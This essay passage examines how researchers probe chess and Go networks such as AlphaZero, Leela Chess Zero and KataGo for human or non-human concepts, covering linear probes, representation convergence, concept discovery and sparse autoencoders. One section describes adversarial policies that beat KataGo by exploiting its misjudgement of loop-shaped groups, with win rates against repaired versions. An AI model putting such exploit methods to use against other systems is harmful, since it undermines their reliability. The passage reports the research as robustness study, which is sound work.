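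Experts have trouble writing down a whole method. Michie and Hayes-Michie observed that the more complex a skill is, the more of it is intuitive and inaccessible even to the expert. Experts do better at explaining single examples, which is also how they teach apprentices. Guid and his colleagues therefore had a chess expert work with a learning program. The program searched for positions that its current rules handled badly, and the expert explained what White should try to do there. If the explanation used a concept missing from the program's vocabulary, such as a barrier that the king can't cross, the expert added it. The program then produced counterexamples, and the expert used them to refine the explanation.

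The result was an ordered list of goals. White pursues the first goal on the list that a short search shows to be achievable. Goals near mate come first, and more general ones, such as pushing Black's king towards the correct corner, come later. The player only has to look a few moves ahead at a time.

Following this list takes longer than following the table. Guid and his colleagues accepted the delay because the fastest move is often fast for a reason specific to the position, and a rule that reproduced it every time would need many exceptions. The table always gives the move with the smallest d(p′), while a learner needs only a rule that eventually brings d down to zero. Many more rules do that, so it is more likely that one of them is simple.

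The team showed the instructions to chess teachers and grandmasters. The teachers found them suitable for teaching, partly because they made the intermediate goals on the way to checkmate clear. Their opinion is encouraging, but we can't tell from it how many pupils could win the ending after a lesson.

There was also more reason to expect success here than with the two bishops, because players had long known how to mate with bishop and knight and already had words for barriers, edges and the right corner. The expert and the program were organising knowledge that people and machines largely shared. Guid and his colleagues showed that their method can turn a table into good instructions when the vocabulary already exists. Trying the method on Roycroft's 23 moves would have tested whether it also works without that vocabulary.

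### Is there a concept to find?

Nobody had a good account of those 23 moves. Roycroft may have missed a compact idea behind them, or there may be no such idea, and the moves work only because a great many separate calculations happen to come out in White's favour. Michie did not assume that every task has a human window, so he treated this as a question to ask about each task.

A fairly short program can generate any endgame table from the rules of chess, so every table has a compact description, though one that is deep in Bennett's sense, meaning that the program takes a long time to run. Kolmogorov complexity therefore can't settle the main question, which is whether a table also has a description that a person can learn and then apply within a few minutes at the board.

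We can't tell whether a pattern exists just from an expert's failure to find one. A better test is to see how many more rules a program needs as it covers more positions. Suppose it needs 40 rules to choose good moves in 1,000 positions from the difficult phase. If 60 rules are enough for 100,000 positions, and also work on positions the program hasn't seen, there is a pattern. If it needs 4,000 rules, it is doing little more than storing the table in another form. The test should accept any winning move, not only the fastest, because an ending could have a simple way to win but no simple way to win quickly.

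A neural network that chooses moves without searching could provide similar evidence. If it is much smaller than the table and still plays unseen positions well, it must have picked up some regularity. In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023) used endgame tables to count a chess network's errors with its search switched off. But a regularity that suits a network might take a person far too long to compute, so researchers would also have to test people. They could turn the program's intermediate features into lessons, teach them to experts, and test the experts on new positions from the same phase. If the experts improved, that would suggest they had lacked the vocabulary.

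Showing that no concept exists is harder. Given a fixed list of features and a limit on rule length, a computer could in principle try every possible rule and prove that none wins the ending. But the proof would cover only rules built from those features, and someone might still find a short rule using features nobody had thought to try.

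## Do self-taught systems form human concepts or foreign ones?

AlphaZero's network can't store a move for every position as an endgame table does, so it has to rely on regularities. These could be the ones people know, such as the value of a rook and the need to shelter the king, or quite different ones that win just as many games.

### Reading a concept from activations

Linear probing is the usual way to look for a human concept in a network. Researchers choose a concept that a program can compute for any position, such as whether the player to move still has both bishops. They run many positions through the network and record the activations z at one layer. Then, leaving the network unchanged, they use some of the positions to fit a concept vector w and a constant b so that ĉ = w · z + b estimates the concept's value. They test how well the formula predicts the concept on the rest.

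For a concept with a range of values, such as how freely the pieces can move, the usual score is

r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c is the true value, ĉ is the probe's estimate and c̄ is the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always gives the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts, researchers can rescale accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1. A probe that is right 90% of the time then scores 0.8.

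The formula has to be this simple because the board determines every concept of this kind. A powerful enough program could compute such a concept from a plain list of pieces, so its success would not be evidence about the network. A linear probe can do little more than add up what the network has already computed.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, used probes to look for human chess knowledge. They took many of their concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional engine whose programmers had written formulas for things like king safety and threats, and added 116 of their own. They fitted each probe on up to 100,000 positions from recorded human games and tested it on about 30,000 others, repeating this for all 20 layers and for many stages of a million-step training run.

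They also probed the raw board, an untrained network and random labels. Without these controls, a high score can mean very little. For instance, the number of pieces each side has is easy to read from every layer, but just as easy to read from the board.

### What AlphaZero learned

Many human concepts became readable during training, including whether the player is in check, whether they can capture the enemy queen, and whether the opponent threatens mate in one. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), a longer preprint of the same study, reports an r² above 0.75 even for Stockfish's overall score for a position, which combines dozens of considerations.

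Most of these concepts were hard to read from the network until about 32,000 training steps, after which accuracy rose quickly. In the trained network, accuracy typically rose over the first ten layers and then levelled off.

McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from the difference in pieces alone. After 128,000 training steps, the best weights for the pieces were close to the values that beginners learn. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who co-wrote the study, compared games between versions of AlphaZero before seeing the other results. The version from step 32,000 beat the one from step 16,000 in all 100 games, which Kramnik attributed to a better grasp of what pieces are worth. He thought the next version improved mainly in king safety. His account fits the probe results well.

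Probes did poorly on the number of pawns standing on the same colour of square as a bishop, and a few other concepts scored near zero throughout. The failures disproportionately involved pawns. The probing method may explain this, because its fitting procedure penalises formulas that use many activations, and pawns can stand on many squares. Stockfish's "imbalance" score, which rates combinations of pieces, was readable in early layers but not in the last one.

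This is good evidence that a system can arrive at human concepts without human games. It doesn't establish that AlphaZero uses them, since a probe may be detecting something that is only correlated with the concept. A probe can also only find concepts that researchers already have, so it can provide evidence about M∩H but not about M−H. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the later layers either select a move or compute features missing from their list. They also used an automatic method to break the activations into recurring patterns, and couldn't explain most of the patterns in later layers. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the preprint of Schut and colleagues' study, gives separate evidence of something unfamiliar, reporting that AlphaZero's games have features that human games lack.

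### Do later layers become alien?

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) makes a bolder claim about later layers. The study probed a 270-million-parameter transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that plays at grandmaster level without search. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) points out that this model learned from Stockfish's evaluations, so it isn't self-taught as AlphaZero is.

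Lomasov and colleagues used probes to look for six chess concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts, where a pawn protects a knight deep in enemy territory. The probes were up to about 85% accurate in layers 2 and 5, but typically only 50 to 65% accurate by layer 15 of 18. If guessing gives 50%, accuracy fell from about 0.7 to between 0 and 0.3 on the rescaled measure. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that early layers represent chess much as people do and that deeper layers "drift toward alien representations".

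A foreign concept could explain the fall, but the network may also have discarded the human concept after using it. A player who has checked that a knight is safe on its outpost doesn't need to keep thinking about the outpost while choosing between two rook moves. The linear probes in this study read the activations from which the network produces its estimate for one particular move. Near the end of the network, those activations only have to encode an evaluation of that move, so we'd expect much of the information behind the evaluation to disappear.

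The network may also still represent the concept in a form that a linear probe can't read. For example, suppose two activations are each either 1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common, and a concept is present when the two are equal. Whatever the value of the first activation, the concept is present half the time, and the same is true of the second. No weighted sum of the two predicts the concept better than always guessing the average, so r² is 0 even though the two activations together fully determine the concept.

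Lomasov and colleagues also tried a small neural network as a probe, which can in principle detect some nonlinear codes. On standard chess it scored between 57% and 67%, while their best linear method scored between 77% and 86%. This is only weak evidence against a nonlinear code, because the dataset had only 1,500 positions and a more flexible probe needs more examples.

So we can't tell from low scores on six human concepts which explanation is right, because a layer of random numbers would score low too. Evidence for a foreign concept has to be positive, such as a direction in the activations that reliably changes the network's moves and that no combination of known concepts can explain. The high scores in early layers are also hard to interpret. Lomasov and colleagues report no probes of the raw input or of an untrained network, so some of the 85% may come directly from the board position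 rather than from anything the network learned.

Lomasov and colleagues' other test used Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on each side's back row so that memorized openings are useless. Strong players labeled 240 positions from Chess960 games, 40 for each of six concepts. When probes fitted on standard chess were tested on these positions, accuracy on knight outposts fell from 83.6% to 72.4% with the best linear method. Across all 18 combinations of three kinds of probe and six concepts, accuracy fell by about 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, with an average of 7.6. The paper's summary describes a drop of 10 to 20%, which is too high for most of these results.

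They take the drop as a sign that the model memorised patterns and did not understand concepts. The model does play much worse at Chess960, so some of its skill must depend on familiar arrangements. But the probe itself may have failed to carry over. If outposts in standard games usually come with a certain pawn formation, the probe may have learned to detect the formation, while the network's own signal for outposts works as well as before. Fitting new probes on Chess960 alone should help separate these possibilities, but 40 examples per concept are too few when each layer has 1,024 activations per token.

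### Late layers in a self-taught engine

Sandmann and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learns from self-play as AlphaZero does. They passed the activations from each layer directly to the part of the network that chooses a move, to see what the network would play if it stopped at that layer. Playing strength rose from about 1,117 Elo after layer 11 to 1,670 after layer 13 and 2,268 for the full network, so the late layers add much of the engine's playing strength.

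Part of it was quite familiar. Sandmann and colleagues calculated how much each possible move would change Stockfish's scores for things like king safety and threats. For each layer, they then averaged these changes, weighting each by the probability the layer gave the move. Early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, while later ones increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

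The team then looked at 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the right move but the full network's final output was a different one. About 87% of these involved a sacrifice. When the team adjusted the activations at layer 13 so that the network put less weight on the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of them. Random adjustments had far less effect on a general set of puzzles. This is decent evidence that the network had dropped the right moves because of a preference for safe play.

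So the late layers of a self-taught network can do something that any player would understand. But the method describes the effects of the moves a layer favours, and only in Stockfish's terms. Sandmann and colleagues accept that Leela probably has features that don't fit those terms, and some of these could be foreign concepts.

### The case for convergence

Foreign concepts should be uncommon if the structure of the world leads capable systems to the same ideas. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, calls one version of this view the natural abstraction hypothesis. Hardly any details of the molecules in a box of gas affect anything far away, and a few summaries such as temperature and pressure capture most of those that do. Wentworth expects many kinds of mind to settle on these summaries because they are useful for prediction. In chess, material balance and king safety might play a similar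 role, since they often still matter many moves later.

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which is that neural networks' representations become more alike as the networks become more capable, even when one network processes images and another processes text. One argument for it is that few representations can meet the demands of many tasks at once.

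To compare two networks, researchers give them matching inputs, such as photographs and their captions. For a local measure, they take one photograph, find the ten others that the image network represents most similarly, and count how many of those ten photographs' captions are also among the ten nearest to the first photograph's caption in the language network. For a global measure, they compare the two networks' patterns of similarity across all the inputs.

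*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that the common global measures favour large networks. Two unrelated networks score higher if their layers contain more activations. Deeper networks also have more layers to compare, so their best match will be higher by chance alone. The local measure is much less affected. With 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours each, unrelated networks should share about 1% (10/1,023) of their neighbours, however large their layers are.

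To correct for chance, Gröger and colleagues shuffled one set of data so that the pictures and texts no longer matched, recalculated the scores, and counted only similarity above the level that shuffled data rarely reach. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction lowered the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to vision models from 0.86 to 0.45 on a standard global measure. When similarity was measured by shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which things are near each other, but they find little evidence that the overall layout converges.

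That conclusion is already disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the global trend can vanish because of how the correction treats the best match across layers, so global convergence is still an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but finds no consensus on what networks are converging to. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) objects that researchers can't assess the hypothesis until they define what counts as the same representation. Almost any two networks will match on a limited set of inputs if the standard is loose enough, but networks of different sizes generally can't meet a strict one.

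Some of the similarity may not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that untrained models scored 0.864 on a global measure of similarity, while trained models scored only 0.612. Networks with the same design can evidently be similar before any training. This objection is weaker against McGrath and colleagues, because they also probed an untrained AlphaZero and found most of the human concepts hard to read from it.

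AlphaZero may be a better test of convergence with people than most vision and language models, which learn from human pictures and text and could pick up human concepts directly. But it is one system in one game, and *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence as largely unexplored in networks that predict the results of actions. Human concepts emerged in much the same way in a second training run of AlphaZero. But in the Ruy Lopez opening, where Black has two replies that experts consider about equally good, two of four runs gave one reply a probability of around 90%, while the other two strongly preferred the other reply.

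Even if superhuman systems converge strongly on the same concepts, no person may have those concepts. If representations become more alike as ability grows, people may lack them only because they are less capable. Convergence would still be good news for teaching, because a concept that is useful to many different systems is less likely to be a quirk of one network.

### Foreign concepts can be worse

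A superhuman program can be wrong when it evaluates a position in a way that no expert recognises, as happens in Go. Players place stones on a grid and capture a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. Strong programs are very good at judging which groups will survive, except when a group forms a loop around enemy stones. They tend to treat such a group as safe until it is too late to save it.

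In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues discovered this weakness by training a program to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. Amateurs could beat the attacker at ordinary Go, but it won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo. Giving KataGo more thinking time didn't reliably help, and attacks still worked when it searched ten million positions per move. One of the researchers learned the attack and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

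KataGo's developer then added positions with loops to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained new attackers against the improved versions. They also tried two other repairs. They put KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence, and they trained a new Go program with a transformer, in case the weakness came from the usual type of network. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, rates the transformer program just short of superhuman strength. The 27% in the table comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI.

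| Program under attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on loops | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same version with more search | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more loops | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

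KataGo needs to search only about 64 positions per move to play at a superhuman level, so these defeat rates are very high. They appear to be the latest published results against repaired programs, but the attackers differ, so they can't be used to rank the repairs. After nine rounds of training, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to earlier attackers, but new ones could still beat it by changing the size of the loop or the stones inside it. People hardly notice such changes, and a novice can learn the defence quickly.

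Tseng and colleagues conclude that the programs "fail to represent a feature (cyclic shapes) that amateur humans easily learn". The inference is reasonable, because someone who had the concept of a loop wouldn't have to learn each variation separately. In the earlier notation, the concept belongs to H−M. The programs must judge whether a group is safe in some other way, which nobody has fully identified. Their judgments agree with human ones in nearly all ordinary games but are badly wrong on loops.

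Several other leading programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt, have the same weakness, so programs can agree and still be wrong. Self-play would rarely expose the mistake, because both sides misjudge loops in the same way and neither is likely to attack one.

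## How can a concept with no human name be found inside AlphaZero?

To fit a probe, researchers need positions that they know contain a concept and positions that they know don't. Nobody can supply those labels for a concept that no human has, so Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's choices instead. When AlphaZero searches a position, it chooses one line of play and rejects others. If there was a reason for the choice, the activations should differ between the chosen line and the rejected ones, even if no human has a name for the difference.

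In one example from Schut and colleagues, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack a weakened black king on f8. Most players would capture on h5 with a rook and continue the attack. AlphaZero instead moves the queen to c1 and starts regrouping on the other side of the board. This eases the pressure on Black's king and gives Black time to respond, but they report that it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. They describe the idea roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that such concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying them.

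### From a choice to a vector

Most positions contain nothing new, so Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's games for positions in which two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, favoured different moves. A concept that explains such a disagreement is probably one that AlphaZero learned late in training. It is therefore more likely to be complex, but it may still be familiar to human experts, since a self-taught system could also learn late an idea that every grandmaster knows.

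They then ran AlphaZero's tree search on these positions. The search gives a best line, the sequence of moves and replies that AlphaZero prefers, and many inferior lines, which it visited less often or rated lower. Write z⁺ₜ for the network's activations after t steps of the best line and z⁻ₜ for those after t steps of an inferior one. The concept vector v is the solution to

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|
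subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

The inequalities require the best line to score at least as high on the concept as the inferior line at every step. The quantity to minimise is the L1 norm of v. Keeping it small tends to set most entries of v to exactly zero, so the solution relies on only a few activations. This is how Schut and colleagues implement their requirement that a concept contain nothing irrelevant.

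Many vectors satisfy the inequalities from a single pair of lines. To narrow these down, Schut and colleagues added inferior lines that branch off from the best line later, after one move, two moves and so on, each of which adds more inequalities. They ignored pairs of lines with similar ratings and visit counts, because AlphaZero might have chosen between them more or less arbitrarily. For concepts that matter only to the side carrying out the plan, they used every second position.

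A plan can also work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece. The method reverses the inequality for these cases. But if v satisfies the reversed inequalities, −v satisfies the original ones, so both versions give the same direction with opposite signs. We therefore can't tell from the calculation whether AlphaZero's plan worked by making the king safe or by avoiding an exposed king.

### A case with three activations

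Suppose a layer has only three activations and the lines are two steps long.

| Step | Best line | Inferior line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 4, 1) | (3, 1, 1) | (2, 3, 0) |
| 2 | (6, 2, 3) | (4, 3, 2) | (2, −1, 1) |

We require the best line to score at least 1 point higher at each step. With only the first step, the smallest vector that meets this requirement would be v = (0, 1/3, 0), because the second activation differs most between the lines. But at the second step that activation is lower in the best line, so this vector fails.

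With both steps, the solution is v = (1/2, 0, 0). The best line scores 2.5 against 1.5 at the first step and 3 against 2 at the second. No other vector produces gaps this large with as small an L1 norm, because at the second step a unit of weight on the first activation adds two points to the gap, while a unit on either of the others adds at most one. If we minimised the straight-line length of v instead of its L1 norm, we'd get about (0.44, 0.04, 0.16), which uses all three activations.

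This example adds the gap of 1 to the published formula, which requires only that the best line score at least as high as the inferior one. The zero vector, v = (0, 0, 0), meets that requirement because both lines then score zero at every step, and its L1 norm is zero, the lowest possible. Taken literally, the published formula therefore always gives the zero vector, which represents no concept.

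Schut and colleagues can't have used zero vectors, because every position would then have fitted every concept equally well. They must have excluded these vectors somehow, but neither the main article nor the appendix to *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* gives a minimum gap or any other rule that would do so. The appendix mentions only a standard solver in cvxpy, a Python package for convex optimization.

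The usual remedy is to require a minimum gap at each step. The overall size of the gaps doesn't matter, because doubling every gap doubles v, but their relative sizes can change its direction. If the example required a gap of 3 at the first step and 1 at the second, the solution would be (3/4, 1/2, 0), a different direction that uses two activations. AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary, so outsiders can't look up which rule produced the published concepts.

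### Why a solution is not yet a concept

It's very easy to find a vector that fits. Suppose the lines are ten steps long and there are six inferior ones, which gives at most 60 inequalities. Layer 19, one of the two that Schut and colleagues searched, has 16,384 activations. With so many numbers to adjust, some vector will almost always satisfy all 60 inequalities. This would be true even if the labels were shuffled at random, so that the inferior line counted as the better one at half the steps. The vector would also need no more than 60 non-zero entries, so it would look simple.

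Evidence for a concept must therefore come from positions that weren't used to find the vector. Schut and colleagues accept that some or many of their candidates represent known concepts or apply only to the position they came from. They then applied two filters meant to remove these candidates.

Using the L1 norm also assumes that a simple concept depends on few individual activations. By this measure, a concept that depends on three activations is simpler than one spread evenly over a thousand. If AlphaZero spreads its most useful concepts across many activations, the method will tend to miss them or find only fragments.

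A line of play can also be good for several reasons at once. It might open a file for a rook, gain space and keep the king safe, and a single vector fitted to it could mix all three. Adding more inferior lines makes such mixtures less likely, but Schut and colleagues note that their method looks for only one concept in a plan that may contain several.

### Trying the method on known concepts

*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* first tests its method on concepts that people had already labelled. The simplest version takes positions known to contain a concept and looks for a vector v such that v · z ≥ 0 for each. The paper reports that this finds high-quality vectors without much data, but its detailed results are more mixed, and some of Stockfish's concepts score 0.0. This may be partly due to the concepts themselves, since McGrath and colleagues' probes also scored near zero on a few.

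These tests are good evidence that the optimisation can recover a concept from well-chosen examples. They are weaker evidence that it can discover new concepts, because then nobody knows which concept a line of play involves or whether it involves just one.

A vector can also separate good lines from bad ones without influencing AlphaZero's moves. To test for influence, researchers can strengthen the vector in the activations and see whether the network's play changes. The preprint includes such an amplification test on labelled concepts, but newly discovered concepts could get through the two filters without passing one.

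### Can another network learn it?

The first filter selects for teachable concepts. For each candidate vector, Schut and colleagues looked for prototypes, which are positions where, at every step, AlphaZero's best line scores at least as high on the vector as an inferior line. They randomly split the prototypes into training and test sets.

The student was an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero, a copy of the network saved partway through training. It had to be competent at chess but lack the concept, so the researchers chose the latest checkpoint whose top move matched the finished network's on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They then trained the student to imitate the finished network on the training prototypes and counted how often the two chose the same move on the test prototypes.

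For each training position, the student's error was

Σ πₜ(a) log( πₜ(a) / πₛ(a) )

where πₜ(a) and πₛ(a) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to move a, and the sum runs over all legal moves. Suppose there are two moves, and the teacher gives them 80% and 20% while the student gives them 20% and 80%. The error, using natural logarithms, is 0.8 × log 4 − 0.2 × log 4, or about 0.83. It falls to zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

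A weak player will probably improve somewhat when a strong one teaches it, whatever the lesson, so Schut and colleagues also trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games as a control. The student that studied a concept's prototypes improved much more on unseen prototypes of that concept. After 50 passes through a small training set, it reached a level that took AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 further training iterations of self-play.

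This is decent evidence that the prototypes share something a network can learn. But the student trained on the prototypes also did better on random positions than the student trained on random positions. If the prototypes taught only a particular concept, we'd expect most of the advantage to be on that concept's positions. An advantage on random positions too suggests that the prototypes were partly just better teaching material, perhaps because they were harder or had clearer answers.

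A better control would use positions that are equally hard and chosen in the same way, but for an arbitrary vector. The appendix to *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* describes a similar control, built from a random concept vector, but the main article describes a different one. Even a random vector has many prototypes. If it had a 50% chance of fitting a position at each of five steps, it would fit one position in 32, or about 3,100 out of 100,000. The real proportion would probably be higher, because the network represents positions one move apart in similar ways. If people learn more from a concept's prototypes than from a random vector's, the selection procedure alone can't explain the difference.

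Testing the student on unseen positions rules out memorisation of those exact positions, but the student may still have trained on near-copies. Two positions a couple of moves apart in the same game can require the same plan with the same pieces, and a random split could put one in the training set and the other in the test set.

The published learning curves also come from a very early student, the checkpoint after 16,000 iterations. If this training run was comparable to the one McGrath and colleagues studied, the student was still learning what the pieces are worth, so some of its improvement could have come from learning ordinary chess.

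The filter removed 97.6% of the candidates, a figure Schut and colleagues present as the result of the 20% rule. By their wording, it is the share of candidates for which they had no student that knew little enough to be taught. We can't tell from it how many concepts a student studied and failed to learn.

The student also has the same design as the teacher, takes the board as input in the same format, and has already gone through the early part of the same training. It receives the teacher's probability for every legal move, while a person who studies a prototype sees only a line of play. A concept could therefore pass this test even if it depended on features that exist only in networks like AlphaZero, or fail even though people could learn it, for instance if every available student had already learned it. The filter is a reasonable way to discard vectors that don't represent anything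 general, but it only tests whether a concept can be taught to another AlphaZero network. Schut and colleagues tested whether people could learn the concepts separately, with grandmasters.

### Does AlphaZero's chess contain more than human chess?

Schut and colleagues decided where to look for foreign concepts by comparing 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from grandmasters' games. They ran both sets through AlphaZero's network and calculated the rank of each set's activations at each layer. A position's activations at a layer form a list of numbers, and the rank of a set of lists is the number of independent directions in it. For example, the lists (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) have rank 2, because the third is the sum of the other two.

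| Layer | Human games | AlphaZero's games | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

AlphaZero's games have 412 more directions (about 5%) than human games in layer 19, the last layer of the network's main body, and 227 more (about 3.5%) in layer 23, which leads to the choice of move. Schut and colleagues treat the number of directions, or rank, as an informal proxy for the number of concepts, so they searched these two layers. At the input, AlphaZero's games have a slightly lower rank, and they take this to mean that more varied positions don't explain the difference.

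That last step doesn't follow. Suppose a network takes two facts about a position as input, each coded as 0 or 1, and computes a third number that is 1 when both are true and 0 otherwise. The human games contain only positions where exactly one fact is true, (1, 0) and (0, 1). AlphaZero's games contain both of those and (1, 1). Both sets have rank 2 at the input. With the third number included, the human positions become (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which still have rank 2, but AlphaZero's set also contains (1, 1, 1) and has rank 3.

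The extra direction represents "both at once", which any player could understand. It's missing from the human games only because nobody happened to reach such a position. A network that computes many such combinations could easily produce a few hundred extra directions from games that just combine familiar features in unfamiliar ways. Schut and colleagues would still count these combinations as superhuman knowledge.

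The size of the difference is also hard to judge. A computed rank depends on the threshold below which the computer treats a number as zero, and the table gives a single figure for each layer, without a range from repeated samples. A difference of 412 directions in layer 19 would be convincing evidence that the two kinds of games are different if two samples of grandmaster games differed by only 10, but it would mean little if they differed by 300.

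### The novelty filter

The second filter applies the same comparison to one concept at a time. From each set of activations, Schut and colleagues extracted a list of basis vectors, independent directions that together describe the set. They then tried to rebuild the concept vector v from the first k basis vectors of each list. Write h₁, h₂, … for the human games' basis vectors and a₁, a₂, … for AlphaZero's. The novelty score is

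min ‖v − (β₁h₁ + … + βₖhₖ)‖² − min ‖v − (γ₁a₁ + … + γₖaₖ)‖²

where each minimum is over all choices of the coefficients β or γ. A positive score means that v is easier to rebuild from AlphaZero's games than from human ones. Schut and colleagues used the same k for both sides, because AlphaZero's longer list would otherwise have an advantage, and they kept a concept only if its score was positive for every k they tried.

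For example, take the vector v = (1/2, 0, 0) from the three-activation case. Suppose k = 2, and the first two basis vectors for AlphaZero's games point along the first and second activations, while those for the human games point along the second and third. AlphaZero's basis rebuilds v exactly. The human basis can't reproduce any of it, which leaves an error of 1/4. The novelty score is therefore 1/4, and the concept passes.

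The printed formula has a small mistake. Schut and colleagues stack the activations with one position per row, so the layer 19 table has 17,184 rows and 16,384 columns. The formula takes its basis vectors from a part of the calculation where each vector has one entry per position, or 17,184 entries. A concept vector has 16,384 entries, so no sum of these basis vectors can rebuild it. Another part of the same calculation contains vectors of the right length, so the mistake is probably in the notation and not in the results.

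The second filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teachability filter. Out of every 10,000 candidates, about 240 would pass the first filter and 175 would pass both.

A more serious difficulty is that both sets of games go through AlphaZero's own network. The human data consists of AlphaZero's representations of positions that grandmasters reached, which don't directly measure how grandmasters think. If grandmasters understand a certain sacrifice but avoid it because they believe it loses, the resulting positions would be common in AlphaZero's games and rare in theirs. The concept could then score as novel even though people already have it.

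The filter could also make the opposite mistake and throw out a concept that is fully foreign to human experts. AlphaZero may represent something important about ordinary positions that grandmasters have reached thousands of times without seeing it. The relevant direction would then appear just as often in the human games as in AlphaZero's.

The filter may also favour AlphaZero. The candidate vectors come from positions in AlphaZero's games, so AlphaZero's basis might rebuild them slightly better even if they had nothing to do with new ideas. Any positive difference is enough to pass, so a slight advantage could let many concepts through. Running the whole procedure on positions from grandmasters' games would help test this. If nearly as many of those vectors passed, the filter would barely separate them from the vectors found in AlphaZero's games.

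The score is reasonable evidence that a concept is more typical of AlphaZero's chess than of grandmasters'. It helps researchers choose which concepts to show experts, who can then say whether those concepts are new to them.

### Describing a concept without a name

A vector that passes both filters still has no name. To get some idea of what these vectors mean, Schut and colleagues drew a graph connecting them to concepts that people had already labelled. The connections depend on how strongly two concepts are related and how often they occur together.

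One new concept had a positive connection to White's space, the area of the board that White controls, and space had a negative connection back to the concept. Schut and colleagues suggest that the plan is to gain space, which is easier for a player who starts with little. The concept was also connected to recapturing in both directions, perhaps because the plan wins back material later.

This is a bit like describing an unknown word by listing the words that often appear near it. The list suggests the general topic but doesn't define the word. Similarly, many different plans gain space and win back material. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be obvious what two prototypes of this concept have in common. They also point out that describing a new concept in ordinary language will make it sound like existing ones, because the description can only use existing words.

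### Sparse autoencoders

A newer family of methods looks for the directions a network uses in general, without starting from a particular choice of move. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), which used models that play chess and Othello, gives the general form:

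x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + b

Here x is the list of activations for one position, each d is a fixed direction called a feature vector, and b is a constant list. The numbers f are never negative, and most of them are zero for any one position. Suppose b is zero, d₁ is (1, 0, 0) and d₂ is (0, 0.6, 0.8). The activations (3, 1.2, 1.6) are then 3 of the first feature plus 2 of the second, and every other f is zero. Training needs no labeled positions. It adjusts the directions so that these sums come close to the real activations while the total of the f's stays small.

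Schut and colleagues found AlphaZero's concepts by looking for sparse ones, meaning concepts that each involve few activations. A sparse autoencoder instead uses few concepts to describe each position, and a concept may be spread over every activation in the layer. It can therefore find widely spread concepts that Schut and colleagues' method would tend to miss.

Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, combined the two approaches on Leela Chess Zero, whose code, unlike AlphaZero's, is open. Poupart trained a sparse autoencoder on the network's activations from good and inferior lines that began at the same position. Training pushed one group of features to be the same for both lines and another group to differ, so that the second group would capture what made the good line better.

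The features didn't separate good lines from inferior ones well. A linear probe using all of them had an F1 score of 0.578, where 1 is perfect and coin flips would score about 0.5 if the two kinds of line were equally common. The features that were supposed to differ scored 0.566 by themselves, barely above the 0.537 for the features that were supposed to be shared. Poupart also picked out individual features by hand and looked at the positions where they were most active. One seemed to be about protecting pieces and another about threats by a rook. A beginner would recognise both, so features found without human labels can evidently still be human concepts.

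In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) give much better evidence that such features affect a network's moves. They studied Maia-2, a network trained to predict the moves of human players at a given rating, including their mistakes. They collected over a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders when set to a low rating but finds the best move when set to a high one. They trained sparse autoencoders with 16,384 features each on its activations, then strengthened the features that matched the chess concept relevant to a position.

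Strengthening the selected features raised the share of best moves in the lowest rating band from 14.4% to 42.7%. Strengthening random features raised it only to 16.3%, so the choice of features mattered. The effect was much smaller at high ratings, where Maia-2 already chose the best move about 89% of the time.

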